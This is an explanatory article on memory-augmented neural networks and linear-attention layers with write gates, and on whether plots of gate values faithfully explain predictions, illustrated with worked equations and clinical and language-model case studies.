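# Explaining neural network predictions by inspecting memory write gates

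## Memory networks and their write gates

A memory-augmented network is a neural network that writes to and reads from a separate memory while it processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a patient's record of hospital visits. A controller reads the input and operates the memory. It is usually a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step the controller computes a number between 0 and 1, called the write gate, that scales how much is written to memory. Researchers have plotted these numbers against the inputs and offered the plots as explanations of the network's predictions. Judging these explanations requires knowing what the gate multiplies and when the multiplication happens.

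Neural networks with external memory go back to the 1990s, when Sun, Giles, Chen and Lee let a recurrent network operate an external stack, as Pérez-Ortiz recounts in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers* (2017). The best-known designs, the Neural Turing Machine and its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), came from Google DeepMind in the 2010s. Graves, Wayne and colleagues introduced the DNC in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016).

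One reason for building memory networks was that a designer can enlarge a separate memory without adding learned parameters. The standard recurrent network of the time, the LSTM (long short-term memory), holds everything it remembers in an internal state. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) point out in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* that an LSTM's number of parameters grows with the square of that state's size, so doubling the memory roughly quadruples the parameters. Graves and colleagues also argued that neural networks were poor at representing variables and data structures and at keeping data over long timescales.

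Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare the controller of a differentiable neural computer (DNC) to a computer's processor and the memory to its RAM. They trained a DNC on randomly generated graphs, then described the London Underground to it, connection by connection, and asked it for a route from Moorgate to Piccadilly Circus. In another task, they gave a DNC only parent, child and sibling relations and asked it who Freya's maternal great uncle was. To answer such questions, the network has to store many small facts and follow them from one to the next.

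### One step of the Differentiable Neural Computer

The DNC's memory is a table M with a fixed number of rows, called slots. Each slot holds a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At step t, the controller receives the current input and what it read from memory at the previous step. It produces an output vector, which contributes to the answer, and interface values, which control the memory.

The DNC then chooses a slot, which it can do in two ways. It can look for a slot whose content resembles a search key from the controller, which is useful for updating something already in memory. This gives a content weighting c, with one number per slot, where a higher number means a closer match and the numbers sum to one. It can also look for free space by tracking how heavily each slot is in use. This gives an allocation weighting a, which is high for slots that are safe to overwrite and zero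 everywhere when the memory is full. An allocation gate g_a, between 0 and 1, mixes the two weightings.

The write gate g_w then multiplies the mixture:

```
w = g_w [ g_a a + (1 - g_a) c ]
```

The result w, the write weighting, sets how strongly this step writes to each slot. If g_w is 0, every entry of w is 0 and the memory does not change. Wayne and Graves describe the controller as choosing at every tick whether to write, but the equation allows it to write to varying degrees.

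The memory update erases first and adds second:

```
M_t = M_(t-1) * (1 - w e^T) + w v^T
```

Here M_(t-1) is the memory before the step and M_t the memory after it. The erase vector e has entries between 0 and 1 and sets how thoroughly to clear each position within a slot. The write vector v is the new content. The product w e^T is a table of the same shape as M, whose entry in row i and column j is w[i] times e[j], and w v^T works the same way. The 1 stands for a table of ones, and the asterisk multiplies entry by entry. For a single number in the memory the whole rule comes to

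```
M_t[i,j] = M_(t-1)[i,j] (1 - w[i] e[j]) + w[i] v[j]
```

so w[i] appears twice, once for the erasing and once for the adding.

After writing, the controller reads from memory. A read weighting assigns each slot a share, and the read vector is the sum of the slots, each multiplied by its share. The DNC can find slots to read by content, as it does when writing, or by moving forward or backward through the order in which it wrote them. A final layer combines the read vectors with the controller's output vector to produce the answer for the step. The read vectors also go back to the controller at step t+1.

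Gates take fractional values because these networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would change the error. An on/off switch doesn't provide this information, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The DNC instead passes the controller's raw number through a logistic sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. As Pérez-Ortiz notes, the gate therefore never fully opens or closes.

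In a small example, a memory has two slots. Slot 1 holds (4, 0), and slot 2 holds (0, 2), which the network no longer needs. The allocation weighting is (0, 1) because only slot 2 is free. The content weighting is (0.8, 0.2) because the search key mostly resembles slot 1. With an allocation gate of 0.75, the mixture of the two weightings is (0.2, 0.8). The erase vector is (1, 1), for full erasure, and the write vector is (10, 5).

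| | Write gate 0.9 | Write gate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write weighting w | (0.18, 0.72) | (0.02, 0.08) |
| Slot 1 after the step, before (4, 0) | (5.08, 0.90) | (4.12, 0.10) |
| Slot 2 after the step, before (0, 2) | (7.20, 4.16) | (0.80, 2.24) |

With the gate at 0.9, the second number in slot 2 becomes 2 × (1 − 0.72) + 0.72 × 5 = 4.16. A later read aimed entirely at slot 2 then returns (7.20, 4.16), which is fairly close to the new content. In the other case it returns (0.80, 2.24), which is mostly the old content. Even with the gate at 0.9, slot 2 moves only 72% of the way to the new vector, because part of the write went to slot 1. The gate value also doesn't determine the size of the write vector, and a fully open gate with a write vector near zero would mainly erase the old content.

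The DNC also uses the write weighting to update its records of which slots are in use and the order in which it wrote to them. A low write gate makes these updates smaller, and the records affect where the DNC later writes and reads.

Other memory-augmented networks use the same structure with different components. In Rae and colleagues' Sparse Access Memory, the network writes either to the slots it has just read or to the least recently used slot, and a write gate, α, scales the write. Greek letters have different meanings in different papers. In the language models discussed below, α is the forget gate and β is the write gate, while in the DNC, β is the strength of a search key.

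### How the gate relates to LSTM gates and to attention weights

The LSTM had gates long before the DNC, acting on its internal state. Write s for that state and u for the candidate new content at a step. The update is

```
s_t = f_t * s_(t-1) + i_t * u_t
```

where f is the forget gate, the share of the old state that stays, and i is the input gate, the share of the new content that enters. Both are vectors with a value for each position in the state. The input gate is the closest relative of the DNC's write gate. The match is inexact, because in the DNC the write gate also affects what survives. With full erasure, slot i keeps a share 1 − w[i] of its old content and takes in a share w[i] of the new, which amounts to an LSTM whose forget gate always equals one minus its input gate. With no erasure the old content stays whole and the write is a pure addition. Pérez-Ortiz likens the erase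 vector to the LSTM's forget gate for this reason. A closed write gate in the DNC guarantees that the step leaves the memory untouched, whereas an LSTM with a closed input gate can still lose everything it holds if its forget gate closes too.

Gate values and attention weights are different quantities, though people often read plots of them the same way. A Transformer, the dominant design for language models since the late 2010s, uses attention to retrieve information from its input. The input is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a key, which serves as its address, and a value, which is its content. To process a token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and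 colleagues, 2026) describes this weighting as a normalisation repeated for every query.

Attention weights sum to 1, so if one token gets a weight of 0.7, all the others share 0.3. Write gates have no such constraint across steps, so a network may set its gate to 0.9 on every word of a document, or to 0.1 on every word. Whether a gate value of 0.9 is high or low therefore depends on the values that network usually produces.

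A write gate also differs from an attention weight in timing, because the network computes the gate when it stores an item and the attention weight at look-up, when the query is known. In the Underground task, the DNC reads the list of connections before the question, so the gate on the connection that mentions Moorgate has the same value whether the question turns out to concern Moorgate or a distant station. If the question had come first, the controller could have carried it forward in its state, and the gate could have depended on it. The DNC's counterpart to an attention weight is its read weighting, which it computes at look-up.

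A write gate also produces far fewer values than an attention mechanism. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one attention mechanism produces 500,500 weights, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. One write gate produces 1,000 values, and each applies to every later query.

### The write gate in current language models

Memory-augmented networks like the DNC never became standard tools. Rae and colleagues wrote in 2016 that these networks had had limited success in real applications, and their computational demands were part of the problem. The researchers measured that a Neural Turing Machine with 64 slots needed about 30 mebibytes of working memory to train on a 100-step sequence, while one with 64,000 slots needed 29 gibibytes. Transformers took over instead. A standard Transformer keeps the key and value of every token it has seen, so it needs no mechanism for choosing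 what to store.

That policy requires a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Write gates returned as researchers looked for methods that need less. Linear attention, a family of such methods, replaces the growing list of keys and values with a single matrix S of fixed size. To store a pair, the model adds the product v k^T to S, and to look something up, it multiplies S by a query q. The matrix has no separate slots, so all the stored pairs share the same numbers. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, note that the size of the matrix limits how many pairs it can hold without interference. A long text exceeds that limit, so the model has to overwrite or forget some pairs.

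Their layer, Gated DeltaNet, does both:

```
S_t = alpha_t S_(t-1) (I - beta_t k_t k_t^T) + beta_t v_t k_t^T
```

S_(t-1) is the memory before token t, k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The write gate is beta_t, which Yang and colleagues call the writing strength, and the forget gate is alpha_t. The model computes both gates from the current token. Both normally lie between 0 and 1, although Yang and colleagues mention a variant in which beta_t ranges up to 2.

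Rearranging the terms makes the rule easier to read:

```
S_t = alpha_t S_(t-1) + beta_t (v_t - alpha_t S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T
```

The forget gate first shrinks the whole memory. The model then looks up the current key in the shrunken memory, and the result, alpha_t S_(t-1) k_t, is in effect its prediction of the value. The bracket is the difference between the actual value and this prediction, which the write gate scales. The layer therefore writes a correction to what the memory already holds, and Cerruti and colleagues centre their account of the whole family on this point.

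For example, suppose the values are single numbers, the key has length one and the forget gate is 1. If the memory returns 4 for this key and the new value is 10, the correction is 6. With the write gate at 0.9, the memory afterwards returns 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, and with the gate at 0.1 it returns 4.6. If the memory had already returned 10, the correction would have been zero and the write would have changed nothing at any gate value.

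Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest why a layer needs both gates. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether each could retrieve a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. A model with the correction rule but no forget gate succeeded 18.6% of the time. Mamba-2, which has a forget gate but no correction rule, succeeded 56.2% of the time, and Gated DeltaNet, which has both, succeeded 92.2% of the time. But forgetting can also reduce retrieval accuracy. On a pass-key test with about 8,000 tokens, the model without a forget gate scored 98.8% and Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8%.

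Like the DNC's write gate, beta in Gated DeltaNet controls erasing and adding together. At 1 it overwrites the value stored under the key, and at 0 it leaves that value unchanged. The DNC also has an erase vector that partly separates the two operations, but Gated DeltaNet does not. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) treats this as a defect and replaces beta with two vectors, an erase gate and a write gate. Kimi Delta Attention, a variant from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, keeps the single write gate and refines only the forgetting, with a separate forget gate for each dimension of the key.

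Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention layers are now common in models with public weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, and GLM-5.3-Flash with 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 attention layers. Olmo Hybrid is much smaller, at 7 billion parameters, but it is useful to researchers because, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, it is almost identical to the earlier Olmo 3 7B apart from its architecture.

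Many recent models have no such layers. GLM-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4 use forms of attention throughout, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2, in which a single input-dependent quantity sets both how much the layer forgets and how much it writes. Even the models with write gates are hybrids. In the Qwen models, every fourth layer is an attention layer that can look up earlier tokens directly.

These gates are also far more numerous than the DNC's single write gate, which can be plotted as one line. A Gated DeltaNet layer consists of many heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, each with its own memory and gates. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (Mia and Amini, 2026) counts 288 such heads in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 768 in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions, so each of the larger two has 768 write-gate values for every token.

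Mia and Amini's own experiment was on the forget gates. They doubled the rate at which every head's memory decays and left all other weights unchanged. On the mathematics problems they used for development, the models' written reasoning became 12.2 to 22.6% shorter, with no detected loss of accuracy, and slower forgetting made it longer. So the gates in these models affect behaviour that a user would notice. But Mia and Amini changed every head at once and measured averages over many problems, so their experiment does not show that one token's write gate explains one answer.

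## What a write-gate explanation claims

*Dual Memory Neural Computer for Asynchronous Two-view Sequential Learning* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2018) gives the clearest example of a write gate offered as an explanation. It describes a network that recommends drugs for hospital patients, and it plots the network's write gates for one patient to show where the network focused. The network, called the Dual Memory Neural Computer (DMNC), adapts the DNC to hospital records that come as two lists of codes, one for the patient's diagnoses in order of priority and one for the procedures in the order staff performed them. The lists differ in length, and the codes do not show which procedure belongs with which diagnosis.

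Each list has its own controller, an LSTM that reads one code per step, and its own memory of 16 slots. After both controllers finish, a decoder reads the two memories and the network gives each of 300 drugs a probability. Le and colleagues built two versions. In late fusion, the memories stay separate until the decoder reads them. In early fusion, each controller can also access the other's memory while reading its list, and a cache lets the controller delay writing an item until a later step.

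The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Le and colleagues used 42,586 admissions, with 6,461 different diagnosis codes and 1,881 procedure codes. Of the 4,781 drug types in the records, they kept the 300 most common, which cover more than 70% of the drug data. They trained on two thirds of the admissions, tuned the models on a sixth and tested them on the remaining sixth.

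They compared the DMNC with simpler models that received the same two lists. Logistic regression treats the codes as an unordered collection. A single LSTM and a single DNC each read the two lists joined end to end. The dual LSTM has one controller per list and no external memory, and WLAS adds attention to that design. In the table, AUC measures how reliably a model scores a drug higher for admissions in which doctors prescribed it than for those in which they did not (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). Precision at 5 is the share of a model's top five recommendations that doctors had prescribed.

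| Model | AUC | Precision at 1 (%) | Precision at 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.1 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Single LSTM | 85.8 | 91.6 | 80.5 |
| Single DNC | 86.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
| Dual LSTM | 85.4 | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| WLAS | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.9 |
| DMNC, late fusion | 87.4 | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| DMNC, early fusion | 87.6 | 92.1 | 82.5 |

Both versions of the DMNC beat every baseline, but the dual LSTM, which has no external memory, comes within about two points of them on all three measures. So a network can reach most of this accuracy without an external memory.

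### One patient's gates

The patient in the case study was a man with ten diagnoses. Gallstones came first, and dizziness, poor circulation in the veins and gastrointestinal bleeding came last. Abdominal pain, tranquilliser poisoning and an acute heart attack were in between. Surgeons had bypassed three of his coronary arteries. From the drugs he received, experts picked five as the reference: docusate sodium (a stool softener), aspirin, heparin, acetaminophen and potassium chloride. The early-fusion DMNC had four of these in its top five, missing heparin. The late-fusion version had three, missing heparin and aspirin.

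Le and colleagues plotted the write gate's value against the codes, in one plot for the diagnoses and another for the procedures. They present the plots as showing the "focus" of the two memories. In their reading, both versions paid less attention to the last diagnoses, which they describe as less severe. They also observe that the early-fusion version kept more information about the procedures, especially those on the heart, and suggest that this may have helped it include aspirin.

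In the preprint, Le and colleagues report no test of this reading, such as changing a gate's value or deleting a diagnosis to see whether the recommendations change. In his doctoral thesis, *Memory and attention in deep learning*, Le (2019) repeats the case study without adding a test and concludes that "we can somehow explain the behavior of our models" by analysing the write gate.

Other explanations fit the same plots. The records list diagnoses by priority, so later diagnoses are usually less urgent. A gate that drifted downwards along the list, whatever the codes were, would produce the same pattern as a gate that tracked severity. Feeding the network the same diagnoses in a shuffled order would distinguish the two. The last entry in this patient's list, gastrointestinal bleeding, can be life-threatening, which hints that the gate doesn't track severity.

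The suggestion about aspirin has a different weakness. It comes from comparing two networks that Le and colleagues trained separately and that differ in both how they share memory and their gate values. Any of those differences could have moved aspirin into the top five for one patient.

### Other gates, other conventions

A reader also needs to know whether a high gate value means more writing or less. It means less in the gates that Munkhdalai and Yu (2016) plot in *Reasoning with Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Language Comprehension*. Their network reads a passage, such as one from a children's book, and fills in the word missing from a question about it. It stores the question in a memory with one slot per word and revises that memory over several steps, using content from the passage.

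Two numbers between 0 and 1 control each slot. The memory key z marks where to write, and a value near 0 means that the passage content replaces the old content. The query gate g then controls whether the revision stands, and a value near 1 restores the old content. Combining the two operations gives

```
new slot = [g + (1 - g) z] * old slot + (1 - g)(1 - z) * passage content
```

If z and g are both 0.1, the passage content makes up 81% of the new slot. If g rises to 0.9, the passage's share falls to 9%. Heavy writing therefore requires both z and g to be low, whereas in the DNC it requires a high write gate.

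In the example that Munkhdalai and Yu plot, the correct answer is "Green". During the first two steps, the gates let through changes at the words "He" and "Meadows". By the sixth step the gates have reached 1, which means closed in this model, and Munkhdalai and Yu interpret this as the model being ready to answer. A reader who assumed the DNC's convention, in which 1 means open, would conclude that the network did most of its writing at the end. The link between closed gates and a settled answer is also an interpretation. The network's equations give answer probabilities at every step, so one could check whether the answer stops changing when the gates close, but Munkhdalai and Yu report only the example plots.

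Other researchers have inferred importance from gates that control retrieval. In *Explicit-Blurred Memory Network for Analyzing Patient Electronic Health Records*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2019) cite the DMNC as one of the few clinical memory networks. They argue that such networks spread past events across memory, which makes the important ones hard to identify. Their own network keeps recent events in separate slots of an "explicit" memory and passes older ones to a "blurred" memory that mixes them. A read gate with a value between 0 and 1 sets how much each memory contributes to the output.

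The researchers plot this gate for three intensive-care patients, one for each prediction task. They conclude that the network gives the two memories almost equal importance when predicting death in hospital, but relies mainly on the explicit memory when identifying which of 25 conditions a patient has. To support the second conclusion, they point out that a version with only the explicit memory did well on that task. Its AUC was 0.767, against 0.760 for the full network, when every condition counted equally, and 0.818 against 0.819 when the researchers pooled all the predictions. These small differences are between separately trained networks and are averaged over thousands of hospital stays, so they are weak evidence of what the gate did for one patient.

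*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) introduces the Thought Gestalt model, a more recent language model with a different kind of gate. The model is a Transformer that processes text one sentence at a time, condenses each finished sentence into a single vector, and stores up to 40 of these vectors. Six of its twelve layers retrieve from the stored vectors by attention, and a memory gate in each of the six multiplies the retrieved content before the layer adds it to the rest of the computation. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland call the gate a "direct readout" of how heavily the model weights its sentence memory at that depth. They found that the gates grew during training and were larger in the later layers, and inferred that these layers rely more on memory.

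This gate scales what the layer reads from memory. Training fixes it at one value per layer, so it is the same for every sentence the trained model processes and cannot distinguish one input from another. Its value is also a poor measure of how much a layer relies on memory overall. If someone doubled a layer's gate and halved every entry of the matrix that turns stored vectors into retrieved content, the two changes would cancel and the model would produce exactly the same text, even though the gate's value had doubled. A better measure would be the size of the retrieved content after gating, relative to the other quantities in the layer.

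The gate also covers only one of two routes out of the memory. The model places the previous sentence's vector at the start of each new sentence, where ordinary attention can reach it without passing through the gate. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland removed this second route, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29.8 to 30.2. It rose much more, to 35.0, when they changed training so that errors on later sentences no longer improved the stored vectors of earlier ones. They cite this larger rise as consistent with their reading of the gates. It suggests that the model's predictions depend on well-trained sentence vectors, but they did not change the gates and measure the effect.

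### Three claims that one plot can support

All these readings are easy to believe, but that does not make them right. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a simple explanation of a complex model will always leave something out.

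The DMNC plots are plausible because they roughly match what a doctor might consider important. If the gate had peaked at an eye operation, also among this patient's procedures, a doctor would have found the plot odd. The plot could still have been faithful, and it could have been useful for showing that the network had learned something irrelevant.

Whether a gate plot is faithful depends on what the person showing it claims. The most modest claim is that the write gate had a higher value at one code than at another, which only describes the computation. A stronger claim ranks the inputs by importance, for example that the heart attack counted for more than the dizziness in the recommendation of aspirin. The person may also use the plot to predict the effect of removing an input, for example that the network would not have recommended aspirin if the heart attack had been missing from the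 record.

Le and colleagues move between these claims within a few sentences. They first describe the gate, stating that higher values mean more information written to memory. Their remark that the network paid less attention to the last diagnoses sounds like a ranking. Their suggestion about aspirin is causal and implies that the network would have made a different recommendation if it had stored less about the heart procedures.

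### The argument in premises

To get from a gate plot to the reasons for a prediction, one has to assume something like the following:

1. The gate value measures how much about that input the network stored.
2. The network later reads what it stored, and this shapes the output.
3. The input's influence reaches the output by no other route.

Therefore, the inputs with high gate values are the reasons for the prediction.

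Describing the gate values requires none of these premises, because the values come directly from the computation. Saying that the network stored more about the heart attack than about the dizziness is an interpretation, and it requires premise 1.

A ranking by importance needs all three premises, with premise 2 in a stronger form. It isn't enough that the network reads its memory at some point, because it may read some items much more strongly than others. Suppose a network stores diagnosis A with a gate of 0.9 and diagnosis B with a gate of 0.3, and the final read then gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 0.8. If influence were the product of the two numbers, A would contribute 0.09 and B 0.24, so B would matter more despite its lower gate.

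An input can also raise or lower a drug's probability, and a write gate does not record which. For example, gastrointestinal bleeding is normally a reason for caution with aspirin and heparin. A network could write that diagnosis to memory with a wide-open gate and use it to lower the probability of both drugs, so an input with a high gate value could be a reason against the recommendation. The DMNC also scores all 300 drugs after a single pass through the record, so the gate values are the same for every drug. The two plots of those values therefore cannot explain why it recommended aspirin and docusate but not heparin.

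Premise 3, which rules out other routes, matters most for inputs with low gate values. If the network stored an input and the stored content shaped the output, then the input was one of the reasons for the output, even if other routes exist. But a claim that an input did not matter, or mattered less than another, fails if that input could affect the output without going through memory. The DMNC has such a route, because its output layer receives the controllers' final states along with what the decoder reads from memory. The controller read the last diagnoses on the list, where the gates were low, just before reaching its final state. Their low gate values are therefore weak evidence that they had little effect.

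Predicting what would happen if an input were removed requires the same three premises and an assumption about the other inputs. The patient's record mentions his heart disease several times, in the diagnoses and in the bypass operations. If someone deleted the heart attack code, the network might still recommend aspirin because of the surgery, even if it had stored, read and used the heart attack code. Deleting a code also changes the controller's state and the gate values at every later step. The plot shows the gates from the run that included the code, so it cannot show how they would have changed without it.

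Some drugs might stay on the recommended list no matter which diagnosis was deleted. Le and colleagues connect docusate with the patient's bowel problems, but hospitals give stool softeners routinely, particularly after surgery. A network that had learned this could recommend docusate for almost any surgical patient without any single diagnosis being the reason.

| Claim | Example | What it assumes |
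|---|---|---|
| Description of the gate | The gate was higher at the heart attack than at the dizziness | Nothing beyond an accurate plot |
| Description of storage | The network stored more about the heart attack | Premise 1 |
| Ranking by importance | The heart attack counted for more in recommending aspirin | Premises 1 to 3, with reading in proportion to storage and in favour of the drug |
| Prediction about removal | Without the heart attack, the network would not have recommended aspirin | Premises 1 to 3, and no other input that makes up for the loss |

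The prediction about removal assumes the most but is the easiest to check, since anyone who can run the network can delete a code and compare the recommendations. Checking a ranking is harder, because one must first define importance and decide how to measure it without using the gates.

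## What the gate value says about what was stored

Under premise 1, the gate value measures how much the network stored about the input at that step. The premise can be false because the amount stored doesn't rise and fall with the gate value, or because the stored content is about a different input.

### The gate is one factor among several

A write gate is a multiplier, so the amount stored also depends on the size of the vector it multiplies. A gate of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.5 stores 0.45. A gate of 0.5 on a vector of length 4 stores 2, more than four times as much, but a plot of gate values would rank the first input higher.

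The DNC and the DMNC put no limit on the length of their write vectors. Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) explain in *Muir* that current language models of the Gated DeltaNet family scale every key to length 1 but leave the values at their natural length, because that length carries information. They also calculate that in Gated DeltaNet-2, where each position of the value has its own write gate, a random nudge to those gates typically changes the memory in proportion to the length of the value. The same nudge therefore typically changes the memory eight times as much for a value of length 4 as for one of length 0.5.

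Attention weights have the same problem. As *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out, a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1. In the language model GPT-2, value vectors with low attention weights can be much longer than the others, so a plot of the weights can systematically understate their contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. For a write gate, the equivalent measure is the length of the vector after gating.

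In the DNC, how much is written also depends on whether the memory has free space. Suppose the memory is full, so the allocation weighting is zero everywhere, and the write gate and the allocation gate are both 0.9. The entries of the write weighting then sum to at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The plot would show a write gate of 0.9 at a step that wrote almost nothing. Each of the DMNC's memories has 16 slots, so a long list of codes could cause this.

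### When the memory already holds the item

Gated DeltaNet writes a correction, so the amount written also depends on what the memory held. Suppose the target value is 1 and the memory already returns 0.95 for this key. The correction is 0.05, and a gate of 0.9 stores 0.045. For a new item with the same target and nothing yet in memory, a gate of only 0.1 would store 0.1, more than twice as much.

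A write gate can open fully without changing the memory, most plainly when the same pair is stored twice. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of this kind of memory, compares how two rules handle this repetition. A purely additive rule wrongly doubles the stored value, while the correction rule leaves the memory as it was. If a patient's record listed the same diagnosis twice, a network with the correction rule could open its gate fully both times and store the diagnosis only once.

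*Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (2026) includes plots of write strength, the gate's value, for small Gated DeltaNet models with four layers of six heads each. Some of the plots are for sequences that contain a repeated block. The gate and the amount written are most likely to diverge on these sequences, because little correction is needed for the second copy if the memory has kept the first.

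Separating the erase gate from the write gate makes the write gate even less informative on its own. In Gated DeltaNet-2, the change to the memory is the gated new value minus the gated content already in memory, which Gangavarapu and colleagues call the effective write. Suppose the memory returns 4, the new value is 10, the write gate is 0.1 and the erase gate is 1, with no forgetting. The effective write is 0.1 × 10 − 1 × 4 = −3, so the memory afterwards returns 1, a drop of three quarters even though the write gate was nearly closed.

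Measuring the effective write fixes this only for comparisons within one head, because each head rescales its output to a standard size before passing it on. If every value in a head were ten times as long and the keys and gates stayed the same, the memory would be ten times as large, but the head's output would barely change. A write of length 2 in one head may therefore matter less than a write of length 0.5 in another.

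### Gates that follow the size of the input

The size of the input can also affect the gate. In *Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition*, Min, Hao and colleagues (2021) came across this while studying a network that turns video of a signer into a sequence of signs. A feature extractor converts the frames into vectors, and LSTM layers read the vectors in order. The training method lets the network output "blank" for most of the video, so its predictions appear as a few spikes at key frames.

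Min and colleagues averaged the gate values in one LSTM layer and plotted them for one training video at several stages of training. The input, forget and output gates all peaked at about the same frames, which were also where the network made its predictions. They found this "quite puzzling", since the three gates should do different things. Each gate has its own weights, but all three receive the same inputs, so the researchers also plotted the lengths of the feature vectors, which rose and fell with the gates.

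This can happen because the gate applies a sigmoid to a raw score. A raw score of 0.5 gives a gate value of 0.62. If the features become four times as long and nothing else contributes to the score, the score rises to 2 and the gate value to 0.88. With the same change, a score of −0.5 falls to −2, and the gate value falls from 0.38 to 0.12. The average gate value therefore rises with the length of the features only if positive scores dominate, which Min and colleagues do not examine.

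They hypothesize that training shrinks the features of unimportant frames. If so, the gate peaks do mark important frames, but the feature extractor selected them before the LSTM received anything. The gate plot would then add little to a plot of feature lengths. It would also be misleading about storage, because a rise in the forget gate means that the LSTM kept more of its old state at the same frames where it let in more new content.

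This evidence comes from a single video, and Min and colleagues did not test the hypothesis by rescaling the features and watching the gates. The pattern also weakened as training went on, especially for the input and output gates, which became larger and smoother. Still, a researcher who plots gates over diagnosis codes could easily plot the length of each code's input vector beside them. If the two curves match, the gate may reflect the length of the vectors rather than the severity of the diagnoses.

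### What an average over many gates hides

The curves in the sign-language study are averages over all the units of a layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) examined individual units. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. For each gate unit, they counted how often its value was below 0.1 (which they call "left-saturated") and how often it was above 0.9 ("right-saturated").

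Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells kept what they held over long stretches of text. No forget gate was closed all the time, and no output gate was consistently open or closed. In the second and third layers, many gates took values near 0 or 1, while those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference between layers in all their models and wrote that they struggled to explain it.

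Averaging such units produces a curve that is hard to interpret. In a layer of 100 input gates, 40 might always be near 1 and 50 always near 0, while the remaining ten respond to the input, five opening for heart conditions and five for bowel conditions. The average would then be about 0.45 for either kind of condition and 0.40 for anything else. This nearly flat curve would not show that the network stores heart and bowel conditions in different units. Averaging also gives a unit whose candidate content is near zero the same weight as one with large candidate values.

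Visual inspection of individual units misses any function that the network spreads over several units, as Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) point out in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They repeated the saturation counts on a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with only 15 units. A few of its gates spent more time above 0.9 as the inputs got longer, but they call such statistics "not easy to interpret". An update gate value of 1 also keeps the old state in their equations but replaces it in Karpathy and colleagues'.

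The DNC's single write gate avoids the averaging problem, but a plot for a language model with hundreds of heads does not.

### A write at one step can be about another

Even if the gate value measured exactly how much was stored, it would not reveal what the content was about. The DNC computes its write vector from the controller's output, which depends on the current input, the controller's previous state and what it last read from memory. When the controller reads "heart attack", it can therefore write mostly information about abdominal pain, which it read two codes earlier. In the early-fusion DMNC, the controller that reads the diagnoses also receives content from the procedure memory, so a write with a high gate value at a diagnosis could store information about an operation.

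Hupkes and colleagues' experiments show how thoroughly a recurrent network can mix its inputs. Their GRU read nested arithmetic expressions, such as ten minus the sum of five and three, one word at a time. They trained a linear model to predict the running total of the whole expression from the GRU's state after each word. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true running totals, compared with only 0.52 for the subtotal inside the current brackets. If a controller like this GRU wrote its state to memory just after reading "three", the memory would receive a running total that depended on every number so far, but a gate plot would attribute the whole write to "three".

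Premise 1 is most likely to hold for the first item on a list, since nothing precedes it. Even then, it isn't guaranteed to hold in the DMNC, which keeps its memories from one of a patient's admissions to the next.

### The DMNC's cache

The early-fusion DMNC also mixes inputs by design. Le and colleagues placed a cache between each controller and its memory, so that a controller can wait for a related event in the other list before writing:

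```
c_t = g_c c_(t-1) + (1 - g_c) v_t
```

Here v_t is the write vector at step t, c_t is the content of the cache, and g_c is a cache gate, which the network recomputes at each step. The network then writes c_t to memory in place of v_t. An ordinary DNC loses the current write vector when the write gate is closed. This version can keep the vector in the cache and write it to memory later.

Suppose the cache starts empty, the cache gate is always 0.5, and the write gate is 0 at the first step and 1 at the next two.

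| Step | Write gate | Content of the cache | What the memory receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 v_1 | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 v_1 + 0.5 v_2 | 0.25 v_1 + 0.5 v_2 |
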